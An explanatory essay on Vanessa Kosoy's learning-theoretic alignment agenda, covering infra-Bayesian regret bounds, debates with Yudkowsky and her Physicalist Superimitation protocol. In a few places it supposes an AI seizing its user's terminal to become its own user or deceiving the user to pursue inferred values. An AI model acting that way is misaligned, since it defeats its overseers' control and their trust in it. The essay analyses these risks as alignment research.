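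The historical record is least useful for estimating how quickly a theory will develop. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked in 1928 for a procedure to decide whether any given logical statement is valid, and within eight years Church and Turing had defined computation precisely enough to prove that no such procedure exists. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people maximize expected utility, but von Neumann and Morgenstern did not publish their derivation of it from simple axioms until 1947. Gottfried Leibniz hoped in the seventeenth century for a calculus that would settle arguments by computation, and Gottlob Frege published the first logic with anything like the necessary power in 1879.

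One could also treat Kosoy's list as a single project. About forty-five years passed between von Neumann's first major theorem about games in 1928 and the main ideas of complexity theory in the early 1970s. At that pace, the missing chapters would be ready in time only if Kosoy's forecast of several decades is right, and perhaps not even then. The work could go faster with more people and better tools, or slower if the earlier theorists already solved the easier problems.

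Kosoy claimed no more than the precedent supports. She noted that a theory of rational agency would have precedents, but that avoiding AI risk as a whole was partly unprecedented. Von Neumann and Shannon had no deadline, and a wrong definition would have done little more than delay them. Her list is therefore decent evidence that people can find a theory of agents, weaker evidence that her agenda will produce it, and almost no evidence that it will be ready in time.

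Kosoy also anticipated the reply that Yudkowsky might think the earlier theories were the work of geniuses whom nobody in the present generation could match. He did not address this possibility, though anyone who believed it would have an obvious reason to want smarter people before attempting the rest.

### The request for an assessment of infra-Bayesianism

Another participant in the thread asked Yudkowsky whether he had kept up with Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism and, if so, whether he understood it well enough to have an opinion. Kosoy seemed to be offering an alternative foundation for the theory of agents, and to consider it significantly more promising than what MIRI had been doing. But very few people were able to judge such claims, so the theory had received little discussion on LessWrong. (The participant's impression was that those who did discuss it were reasonably impressed.)

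The participant pointed out that Yudkowsky had repeatedly called other people's work unpromising. This suggested that he thought the same of infra-Bayesianism, but only if he had paid it enough attention to have a view. The participant was "hesitantly optimistic" that Yudkowsky had not paid it that much attention.

Yudkowsky does not appear to have answered. His silence could mean that he had not read the work, had read it without reaching a conclusion, or did not get round to replying. MIRI's praise for infra-Bayesianism in 2020 does not establish his own view. The lack of a reply makes it harder to weigh the two positions, because he is one of the few alignment pessimists with long experience of the theory of agents.

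### "Back off and augment"

Their later exchange was about whether theory can solve alignment at all. In her review of Christiano's essay, Kosoy divided people in the debate into "Prosers" and "Poets", names she hoped were ridiculous enough to prevent hostility between the camps. Prosers tend to expect gradual progress in AI and to rely on experiments with existing systems, while Poets tend to be more pessimistic and to value solving problems on paper before they show up in real AI. She placed herself among the Poets and called Yudkowsky a typical one.

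In a comment, Yudkowsky agreed that experiments on weak systems would not be enough, but he didn't think paper solutions would work either. He urged humanity to "back off and augment" its intelligence, rather than back off and find a clever theory.

Kosoy thanked him, corrected her text and asked how augmented humans would solve the problem, and whether they would use something other than clever theory and tests on weak systems. Yudkowsky replied that they could solve it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. He said he had guesses, but any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder". One reader found this reply coy. Another compared it to OpenAI's plan to leave alignment research to future AIs, with enhanced humans in place of the AIs.

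Kosoy's question shows that Yudkowsky must think present-day people are too bad at telling which of their own ideas will fail. He cannot think that theories and experiments are useless in anybody's hands, because augmented people would presumably still have to work with them.

Yudkowsky had explained some of his doubts about proofs in 2021, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, proposed that developers should never deploy a system without mathematically proven limits on its behaviour. He argued that computers can check proofs with little computation, and that an early AI theorem prover called GPT-f could already prove 56% of the theorems in one large library. AI provers have since become far stronger, but Yudkowsky's objection was about which theorem to prove, not how hard it would be to prove it. For example, a proof that the arithmetic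 inside a neural network stays within a certain margin of error would not make the system safe, because the lethal danger does not come from rounding errors.

He thought the difficulty would remain even if a completely different kind of AI replaced neural networks. Programmers might be able to read the AI's goal in terms they understood, but they would still rely on informal reasoning to conclude that the goal meant what people wanted. He said there was a large gap between what people can prove and what they want to be true.

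Kosoy also thinks that a proof is only as good as its assumptions, but she believes researchers can do much to check them. She wrote that before running a powerful AI, the one thing she would absolutely have to know is that it is aligned. Her evidence would be a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had been confirmed by computational experiments and by other sciences, such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Yudkowsky allowed in 2021 that the gap might be a solvable problem, so they disagree mainly about whether people as they are now can solve it, and extra time would not settle that disagreement.

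They also want to build different things. Yudkowsky has favoured a restricted AI that does one job and accepts correction from its operators (corrigibility). Kosoy is pessimistic about finding a mathematical definition of corrigibility, and thinks it would be easier to align a full superintelligence that has learned what its users value. MIRI's failure to solve corrigibility is therefore weaker evidence against her agenda than it might seem, although it doesn't show that learning values is any easier.

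### A pause and its limits

Kosoy and Yudkowsky agree that the world should stop making AI more capable for now. In the December 2023 review, Kosoy wrote that the sane response to so much uncertainty was to stop and "think long and hard first". She compared AI developers to a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to direct it away from Earth. In the analogy, the company does not understand the theory, and when it tried the method with nuclear weapons, it burned an area it wasn't supposed to.

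She reached this conclusion while agreeing with Christiano that Yudkowsky was often overconfident. Both cited his mistaken prediction that physicists would not discover the Higgs boson. But she thought Christiano had failed to answer Yudkowsky's point that if engineers overlook something important in a rocket's design, the mistake is much likelier to blow the rocket up than to save fuel. In her view, few of the possible outcomes from AI are good either, so people who are unsure how AI will behave should be more worried.

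Kosoy wrote that researchers were very far from exhausting what they could learn from theory and from experiments on existing algorithms, so such a pause would leave her plenty of research to do. She has also said that she supports advocacy for an AI pause. Commenting on behalf of CORAL, she promised that the group would vocally support a global moratorium that applied to CORAL itself.

In the same comment, Kosoy says she hopes that CORAL will eventually build a superintelligence based on its own alignment proposal, once the theory is "much, much more developed" and the group has tested the assumptions extensively. The tests would include building scaled-down models and examining their inner workings with tools that come out of the theory. She adds that waiting for even stronger evidence must also have become infeasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence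 and refuse to coordinate on a pause. In that case, CORAL does not commit to waiting for a worldwide academic consensus, which she thinks would never come.

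## What the agenda's theorems prove

Most of the theorems in the agenda's recent papers are regret bounds, which limit how much reward an agent loses because it has to learn about its environment. They show that some agents can learn to act well without a complete description of the world, but so far only in fairly simple settings, and none of the theorems is about alignment yet.

### Regret over T steps

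Suppose an agent takes T steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for these rewards, and V* for the average reward per step of the best policy for that environment. The agent's expected regret is

R(T) = T × V* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where E means the average over all the chance events involved.

An agent that never learns keeps losing about the same amount per step, so its regret grows in proportion to T, the number of steps. If regret grows like √T instead, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero like 1/√T. For example, an agent whose regret is at most √T loses at most 100 over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and at most 1,000 over a million steps, or 0.001 per step.

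The square root comes from noise in the rewards. After an agent tries an option n times, its estimate of the option's average reward is still off by about 1/√n, so it can't reliably avoid mistakes of that size. Over T rounds, these mistakes add up to about 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T, or roughly 2√T. For many problems, theorists have proved that no agent can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

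Kosoy wants the cap to hold in every environment of a class, not only on average over a prior. Suppose the prior gives the true environment a weight of 0.001. A policy that fails completely there and does perfectly everywhere else still loses only 0.001 per step on average. An average loss of B guarantees only that the loss in an environment with weight w is at most B/w. A prior that favours simplicity gives a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ to an environment that takes n bits to describe, so the guarantee is worthless for anything as complicated as our universe.

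The difference matters less in the very long run. David Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism as a scholar at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and compared it with older theory in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. He presents a standard theorem about countable, learnable classes of environments, with a prior that gives each environment some weight. If an agent's regret per step, averaged over the prior, vanishes as its lifetime grows, so does its regret per step in every environment. The theorem does not establish how long this takes, and it doesn't apply to classes that no agent can learn.

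### Traps and passwords

Matolcsi gives a simple example of a class that no agent can learn. In world 1, an agent earns 1 at every step if its first move is left and 0 at every step if its first move is right. In world 2 the rewards are swapped. Over T steps, a policy that first goes left with probability p has expected regret (1 − p)T in world 1 and pT in world 2. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, whatever p is. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in until after its first move, when its rewards are already fixed.

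A prior gives the agent a reason to choose, but it doesn't guarantee low regret. If the agent assigns world 1 a probability of 99%, it goes left and has an average regret of only T/100, but it still loses everything in world 2.

Matolcsi writes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps, and that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to provide one. This gap is awkward because the programme is meant to prevent an irreversible mistake. To keep traps out of their regret bounds, some theorists require that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other, while others restart the world after each episode.

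Even without traps, learning can be impractically slow. Suppose a box with a 20-bit password gives a reward of 0 for every wrong guess and 1 per step once the agent has entered the right one. An agent that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 guesses on average to find the password among the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, and after 10,000 guesses it still has a 99% chance of being locked out. Each extra bit doubles the average number of guesses, so a 40-bit password takes about 550 billion. Yet a program that simulates the box needs only a few lines of code and the password itself, so the environment is very simple by the standard of Occam's razor.

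So no useful regret bound can cover every environment with a short description. Theorists have to assume some structure that lets the agent learn about one option by trying another. Most of the agenda's theorems are about *bandits*, in which an agent chooses repeatedly from the same options, called arms, and its choices don't change the situation it faces next. With K unrelated arms, the best possible regret is about √(KT), which is less than T only after K steps, or about a million steps for the password box. But if the payoffs of all the arms depend on a few unknown numbers, the bound can depend on the number of unknowns instead of the number of arms.

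### Worlds the agent cannot describe

Classical regret bounds also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. The real world almost certainly breaks this assumption, because it is larger than the agent and contains the agent and others like it.

Other agents make it hard to learn to play well, even in a small game with known rules. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to play well against everything in the class may itself fall outside the class. If both players use strategies that fall outside it, each faces an opponent they had ruled out.

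Matolcsi shows that low regret on every hypothesis in an agent's class, even a large class, does not guarantee that the agent will cope with an environment outside it. Suppose all the agent's hypotheses are bandits, and one of its two actions is always worse than the other. Consider a policy that takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to the good action for ever once the pattern breaks. If the observations are like fair coin flips, the policy takes the bad action 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times on average, and the average is not much higher for any other bandit. Its regret is therefore tiny throughout the class. But in an environment where the observations always alternate between 0 and 1, it takes the bad action for ever.

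Adding environments that can produce this pattern doesn't solve the problem, because the policy could have the same flaw for a different pattern. Matolcsi's next example is a sequence that marks which numbers are square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1). The sequence is natural, but under a class of models with finitely many states, it could arise only by a freak coincidence.

Matolcsi concedes that it's unclear why any real agent would have such an odd flaw, so he also considers the policy that is best on average under a prior, which can also fail. In his example, the environment sends the agent messages in Morse code, promising a reward if it keeps taking the bad action until a certain step. When the reward doesn't come, the environment sends an apology and another promise. With a suitable prior, the agent complies for a substantial fraction of its life, because every hypothesis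 that predicted the messages also predicted that they would be true. This prior is contrived, but the example shows that being optimal on average does not guarantee sensible behaviour outside the class.

### How infra-Bayesianism handles partial knowledge

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Matolcsi discusses a sequence from a 2011 paper by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. Its even-numbered digits follow a simple rule, but its odd-numbered digits may follow no rule that a computer could apply. A person would soon notice the rule for the even digits. An ordinary hypothesis also has to give probabilities for the odd digits, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave them out.

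The mathematical object for this is the *credal set*, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means the set contains every mixture of its members, and adding these mixtures never changes the worst case. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates credal sets with an urn containing 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and all we know is that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. In the worst case the bet is worth $30, and so is the opposite bet on black. With an urn known to be half red, each bet is worth $50. Experiments show that people do value bets on the unknown urn less. No single probability can explain this, because the values of the two opposite bets would have to add to $100.

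An infra-Bayesian agent judges each action by its worst case within a hypothesis. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, arm A's average payoff is between 0.4 and 0.6 and arm B's is between 0.3 and 0.9, and both averages may shift unpredictably within those ranges. The worst case is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, so the agent chooses A and can count on an average of at least 0.4 per step. A Bayesian who thought all values in each range equally likely would expect 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B, and would choose B.

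If B in fact pays 0.9, the infra-Bayesian agent may be missing out on 0.5 per step. Its regret doesn't include this loss, because infra-Bayesian regret has a different V*:

V* = the maximum over arms of (the minimum expected reward over the arm's credal set).

Here V* is 0.4. The agent is compared with someone who knows which hypothesis is true but not what the environment will do within the limits that hypothesis sets.

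The agent also has a prior over hypotheses. It assumes the worst within each hypothesis and averages the resulting values across hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Suppose there is a second hypothesis, under which A's reward is the same as before but B's is between 0.7 and 0.9, and the agent gives each hypothesis a weight of one half. A is still worth 0.4. B is worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.7, which is 0.5, so the agent now chooses B.

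### The update rule

The least familiar part of the theory is how an agent updates its beliefs. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, programmed a simple version into a working agent. Each hypothesis is a set whose members each consist of a probability distribution and a constant. When an observation rules out some possible futures, a Bayesian agent ignores them from then on, while the infra-Bayesian agent adds to the constant the reward it would have expected from them.

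Keeping this reward stops the agent from abandoning a good plan halfway through. Suppose a lamp will turn either green or red. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it turns green, and can take a safe reward of 0.4 or gamble if it turns red. The hypothesis contains two distributions. Under distribution 1, the lamp has an 80% chance of turning green and the gamble gives a reward of 0. Under distribution 2, the lamp has a 20% chance of turning green and the gamble gives a reward of 1.

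| Plan if the lamp turns red | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Play safe | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 | 0.52 |

Before the lamp lights up, gambling is the better plan. If the lamp turns red, an agent that applied Bayes' rule to each distribution would see a worst case of 0 for the gamble and 0.4 for playing safe, and would switch to playing safe. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the 0.8 and 0.2 from the green branch as constants, so it gets the same figures as before and still gambles. It then rescales everything, which does not affect the ranking.

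If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, this rule is the same as Bayes' rule. When Aryal and colleagues gave their agent hypotheses of this kind, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test environments.

They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice in advance. A closed box contains 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An open box always contains 1. Taking only the closed box is better on average than taking both if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose accordingly. But the programmers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

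### Regret bounds for imprecise bandits

Kosoy's 2024 paper, her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, includes the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a roughly constant number of leisure trips, but their choice between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. The city can learn the total number of trips from experience, but it has to treat the split between the two destinations as if an adversary chose it.

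The main theorem has four assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an arm.
- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too abruptly with it.
- A limited number of unknown parameters determine the restrictions, in a linear way.

Under these assumptions, Kosoy proved that regret over T steps grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms. This bound grows with the square of the number of unknown parameters. It also grows as the restrictions come closer to touching only the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error about a restriction can then greatly change the worst case. If there is a clear enough gap between hypotheses that recommend different arms, regret grows only logarithmically in T.

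The algorithm behind the theorem is optimistic in choosing among hypotheses, but it evaluates each one pessimistically, by its worst case. It picks the remaining hypothesis with the highest worst-case reward and plays the best arm for it. If the agent receives at least that reward, it is doing well. If it receives less, the outcomes conflict with the hypothesis, and the agent can rule out much of what it had considered possible. This can happen only a limited number of times.

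The restriction to equations is serious because much everyday knowledge takes the form of inequalities, such as "this road is never slower than that one." Kosoy constructed a family of problems that come closer and closer to inequalities, and showed that regret in D dimensions can grow about as fast as T to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1). The exponent is 1/3 in 4 dimensions but 0.9 in 21, where the agent barely learns. Inequalities are less of a problem when there are only a few arms, as in the example of A and B, because older algorithms for adversarial bandits already work there.

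### From bandits to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in bandit problems, an agent's actions change the situation it faces next. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) took a step towards reinforcement learning by generalizing the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. When an agent has a best guess about its environment, some other hypotheses will make such similar predictions that the agent can't tell them apart from the guess by acting. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent risks losing if one of these is true, assuming it acts as cautiously as possible.

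In the coefficient dec(ε), ε is how different two hypotheses can be before the agent would notice. Appel and Kosoy proved that regret is at most about 2T × dec(ε) plus a term for overoptimistic predictions, with ε shrinking roughly like 1/√T. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, the first term grows like √T. They also proved that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^p for any fixed p < 1. The coefficient therefore nearly separates problems that agents can learn at a reasonable rate from those they can't.

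The agent also needs to make predictions from incomplete hypotheses, so Appel and Kosoy designed a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money when the market's predictions conflict with that hypothesis. Another bettor makes money when the market expects too much reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never grows. No bettor can therefore keep winning for long, so the market can't keep making the same mistake.

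Appel and Kosoy applied the theory to linear bandits and to reinforcement learning with a finite number of states and actions. For linear bandits, they reduced the cap from the square of the number of parameters to the number of parameters. In the reinforcement learning setting, the agent acts for T episodes of H steps each, and the world restarts after every episode. With S states and A actions, regret is at most about H × √(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew like T to the power 2/3. Over a million episodes, the factor that depends on T is 1,000 in the new bound and 10,000 in the earlier one.

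This is far from real life. With 100 states, 10 actions and episodes of 10 steps, the cap is about 31,600 × √T. Total regret can never exceed about T in this setting, so the theorem gives no useful limit until the agent has completed roughly a billion episodes. An actual agent might learn much faster, since the theorem gives only an upper limit. The restarts also remove any trap that lasts beyond one episode.

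### Predictions with several right answers

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without actions or rewards. One of its examples is a messaging app that suggests a set of emojis, since several may suit a conversation. The app makes an overconfident mistake if the set leaves out the emoji the user chooses, and an underconfident mistake if the set includes an unsuitable one. It never finds out about underconfident mistakes directly, because an emoji that nobody has chosen may still be suitable.

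In the classical theory, where each case has one right answer, the worst-case number of mistakes over N predictions either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous prediction adds exactly one possibility, growth in proportion to √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The class of rules the learner considers determines which of these applies.

The theorem still assumes that one of these rules is true, so infra-Bayesianism has not entirely eliminated realizability. The assumption is weaker than the classical one because a true rule can leave a great deal open. Kosoy reported that the usual methods for dropping the assumption did not seem to work here.

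### Bounds a computer can achieve

An algorithm can satisfy a regret bound and still take longer than the age of the universe to choose its next action. Kosoy's 2024 thesis does not account for computing time, and Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning algorithm is not efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published the first of these bounds with a fast algorithm. The bound applies to linear bandits in which the set of arms and the set of possible outcomes are both balls, such as discs or solid spheres. The algorithm's computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of steps.

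The simpler version of the algorithm plays one arm for a block of n steps and averages the outcomes. If the average conflicts with its beliefs about what is possible, it updates them. Such a block can increase regret by as much as n, but there are few of them. Each of the other blocks adds only about √n, because the average is accurate to within 1/√n. Over T steps there are T/n blocks, so these additions total about T/√n. For a million steps, the best choice is n = 10,000, which makes both sources of regret about 10,000. In general, regret grows like T to the power 2/3.

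The better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes have clearly gone wrong, which reduces regret to about √T, or 1,000 for a million steps. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement after Kosoy and Pathak gave it their notes.

Kosoy and Pathak also proved that small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning it has no fast algorithm unless every problem in a large, well-studied family does. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. This is bad news because lists of outcomes are much more natural than balls. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't quickly work out its best action. In another case, finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

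| Result | What the agent faces | Growth of regret or mistakes | Fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2024 | Linear bandits | √T, or log T with a gap | Not studied |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | Linear bandits | √T | No |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | Reinforcement learning with finitely many states, in episodes | √T | No |
| Kosoy, 2025 | Prediction only | Constant, √T or T | Not studied |
| Kosoy and Pathak, 2026 | Linear bandits with balls of arms and outcomes | √T | Yes |

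No result in the table covers the kind of agent that matters most for alignment, which is one that has a single long lifetime in a large world it can only partly observe.

### The objection to worst-case reasoning

In her thesis, Kosoy says the adversary is only a mathematical way to represent caution about things the agent can't quantify. She is replying to the objection that assuming the worst seems likely to paralyse an agent, since almost any action might lead to disaster, and that most of the world is not out to get us. The regret bounds provide a more interesting answer. Suppose arm B always pays 0.8. The hypotheses that it pays between 0.3 and 0.9 and that it pays between 0.7 and 0.9 are then both true. An agent with low regret under *every* true hypothesis must end up earning at least about 0.7 per step, even though the vaguer hypothesis guarantees only 0.3. Appel and Kosoy point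 out that such an agent does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

Theorists in adversarial reinforcement learning usually compare the agent with the best course of action in hindsight. That standard is too demanding for some problems with incomplete hypotheses, because the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

This answer works only if the agent has a sufficiently precise true hypothesis, and the losses from lacking one can be large. Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on two arms that gave a reward 30% and 70% of the time. In risky worlds, the better arm also had some chance of a reward of −1,000. The agent treated "safe" and "risky" as possibilities inside a single hypothesis, without assigning them probabilities. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 65%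 for a Bayesian agent that had wrongly put the chance of a risky world at 1%. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew this percentage. Each use of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent must have chosen it about 99 times. Whether such caution is sensible depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much we trust the prior. Designers therefore still have to choose which uncertainties the agent should average over and which it should guard against. The "trap" in this experiment was milder than the kind that learning theory can't handle, because the agent could carry on as before after losing 1,000.

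Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", although he thought it plausible that the theory was a step in the right direction. (He set out his broader doubts in a less technical post, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*.) He was writing in early 2023, before any of the papers in the table appeared. Those papers partly address his criticism by giving explicit bounds for several classes of incomplete hypotheses. But his verdict still seems right for general environments, which were his subject, because if the only true hypothesis an agent can consider is vague, the guarantee is weak even if the agent has no regret.

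The theorems about actions also take the reward as given, as a known function of the agent's actions and observations. The same proofs would therefore apply to an agent whose goal was to harm people. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory, allows goals that refer to things the agent never observes, but the designers still have to give the agent the right goal.

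## From theorems to an aligned AI: the proposed protocol and its assumptions

Kosoy proposes giving an AI the right goal through Physicalist Superimitation, a protocol in which the AI works out what its user values and then pursues it more competently than the user could. She has since renamed it Computational Superimitation, or COSI. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls the protocol informal and says the case for a mathematical theory of agents is much more robust than the case for this particular use of it.

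### What a proof would achieve

The cryptographic proofs that Kosoy takes as her model typically show that anyone who could read the encrypted messages could also solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. Usually nobody has proved that the problem is hard, but the proof replaces many questions about the protocol with the single question of how hard the problem is, which mathematicians everywhere can work on. If the problem turns out to be easy, it is clear which systems need to be replaced.

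Kosoy told Petillo that her theory of agents might produce only conjectures about which algorithms are safe, but that cryptographers also rely on conjectures, some backed by very strong evidence. Cryptographers' assumptions are about mathematics, and people have spent decades trying to break them. But an alignment proof would also need assumptions about brains, computers and physics, which nobody has tried to break in the same way.

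Kosoy told Petillo that people who rely on data alone to extrapolate from existing AI systems look one step ahead and can miss a cliff three steps ahead. She compared AI with climate change. Because physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, scientists can predict conditions nobody has observed, though they are unsure exactly how many degrees it will warm. If they had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could argue forever about whether something else was causing the warming. Kosoy thinks AI researchers are in that position now.

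Climate scientists trust the physics partly because it has passed many experimental tests, and a theory of agents has no such record. Kosoy told Petillo that she planned to set up an experimental group to work closely with her, but had not yet done so. She also pointed out that algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study them without waiting for measurements.

### The argument from unexplained aspects of agency

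Kosoy argued for studying every aspect of agency, such as an agent's ability to reason about agents like itself. If one aspect is left unexplained, she reasoned, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and an AI with it is probably unaligned. Both claims are open to doubt.

The claim about weakness assumes that protection has to come from a powerful AI. Yudkowsky partly agrees, arguing in *AGI Ruin* that humanity can't just retreat to solving safe, weak problems. But MIRI's leaders now hope for protection from an international agreement, which doesn't require an aligned AI. An AI can also be very strong in one area while lacking much of what Kosoy means by agency. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. Defending the world would take far broader abilities than Go does, but nobody has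 shown that it would take every aspect of agency.

The claim about misalignment is too strong for some aspects of an AI. An unexplained improvement in its memory might make it more capable without changing its goals. People also use things safely before they understand them. Doctors gave patients anaesthetics for generations without knowing how the drugs worked, because they could learn the right dose from patients who reacted badly. Developers can't learn that way once a single mistake can kill everyone, but they can still learn from weaker systems. How much this helps depends largely on whether the unexplained aspect works the same way in stronger ones.

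The argument is more convincing when many aspects are unexplained. Suppose each unexplained aspect has a 10% chance of spoiling an AI's goals, independently of the others. With three, the AI has a 73% chance of being aligned, but with twenty the chance is only 12%. This is a good reason to explain most of the important aspects, though it does not show that people need a complete theory.

### A world without a privileged observer

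The protocol uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy and Appel set out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The theory is meant to let an agent describe the world without treating its own point of view as special.

AIXI and similar agents describe the world in terms of their own observations. For them, the laws of physics are not a complete hypothesis, because predicting what a camera will record also requires extremely complicated rules for translating particles and fields into pixels. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave an example of the trouble this causes. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, every pixel turns black, and the agent might suspect that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss the idea, because describing one particular camera in the language of physics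 takes an enormous amount of information. But "all black" is a very short description in the language of pixels, so the agent takes the idea seriously.

A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the history of the physical universe, the outputs of programs, and how the two are connected. For example, the number on a calculator's screen depends on what 7 × 9 is. Kosoy and Appel use such connections to define what it means for a universe to run a program. A universe is running a program if it would look different depending on whether the program outputs 0 or 1. Marcus Ogren explains in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) that not running a program is a demanding condition. If a universe does not compute 7 × 9 anywhere, nobody in it works out the product in their head or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

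The agent finds its place in the universe by looking for its source code. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the universe would look different depending on which hand its program raised on seeing one. The theory also treats people as programs, so an AI can look for them in the same way.

A physicalist agent's goals are about which programs run and what they output, so two agents with different sensors can have exactly the same goal. Even defining a shared goal is hard for agents whose goals refer to their own observations.

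In the original theory, every hypothesis had to allow for the possibility that all programs were running. Kosoy called this limitation by far the theory's biggest issue. Infra-Bayesian agents judge their actions by the worst case. If an agent wanted to prevent a simulation of somebody in pain, it had no reason to act, because in the worst case the simulation ran whatever the agent did. Ogren's article removes this limitation by starting from the cases in which no more programs run than the physics requires. Kosoy considers the problem at least seemingly solved.

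### Finding the user and inferring their values

Physicalist Superimitation goes through these steps for each hypothesis about the universe:

1. Find all the agents.
2. Identify the user among them. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the user values it.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it uses the utility function of the user it found there.

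To find agents, the AI needs a way to measure how much a program behaves like one. Kosoy proposes finding a goal and beliefs that explain what the program does. The program's score is then roughly the number of bits needed to specify behaviour that achieves the goal at least as well as the program does, minus the number needed to describe the goal and beliefs. A rock scores about zero because doing nothing takes few bits to specify.

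The subtraction answers an objection from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal, because any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal of behaving in exactly that way. But such a goal takes about as many bits to describe as the behaviour, so it scores about zero and a simpler goal scores higher.

Treating people as programs also helps determine where a person ends. If designers connect an AI to sensors on the user's muscles, the AI may learn goals about the sensors. If it instead looks for the program the user's brain is running, it can consider private thoughts as well as movements. Kosoy does not know how this would work in practice for humans.

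Kosoy suggests that the AI could identify the user by starting up in a room with one person. The person can read everything the AI writes, and the AI watches the person through a camera. They influence each other quickly and directly, and no other agent has such a connection to the AI at that time. The designers would have to make sure that no other agent was in the room and that they had set the threshold for agency correctly. Otherwise, she warns, they risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film about a scientist who accidentally merges with an insect.

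*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a critical essay on LessWrong, objects to defining the user as whoever has access to a certain terminal, because the AI might seize the terminal and become its own user. Kosoy's protocol is less vulnerable to this because it identifies the user from the AI's early history. The essay's more general objection is harder to answer. Even if a clean mathematical definition of the user exists, it would be hard to recognize, because unnoticed philosophical confusions could make a wrong definition look right.

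The protocol aims to discourage manipulation by having the AI act on the values the user had before the AI began to influence them. The AI therefore gains nothing by turning the user into someone who is easier to please. The user's past is enough because a program determines what the person would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. This removes only one motive for manipulation, since the AI might still deceive the user to achieve something it believed their past self wanted.

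If that belief were wrong, the user might be unable to correct it, because the protocol does not aim for corrigibility. But Kosoy may have been too pessimistic about formalizing corrigibility. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary of two papers for the AAAI 2026 conference, treats it formally.

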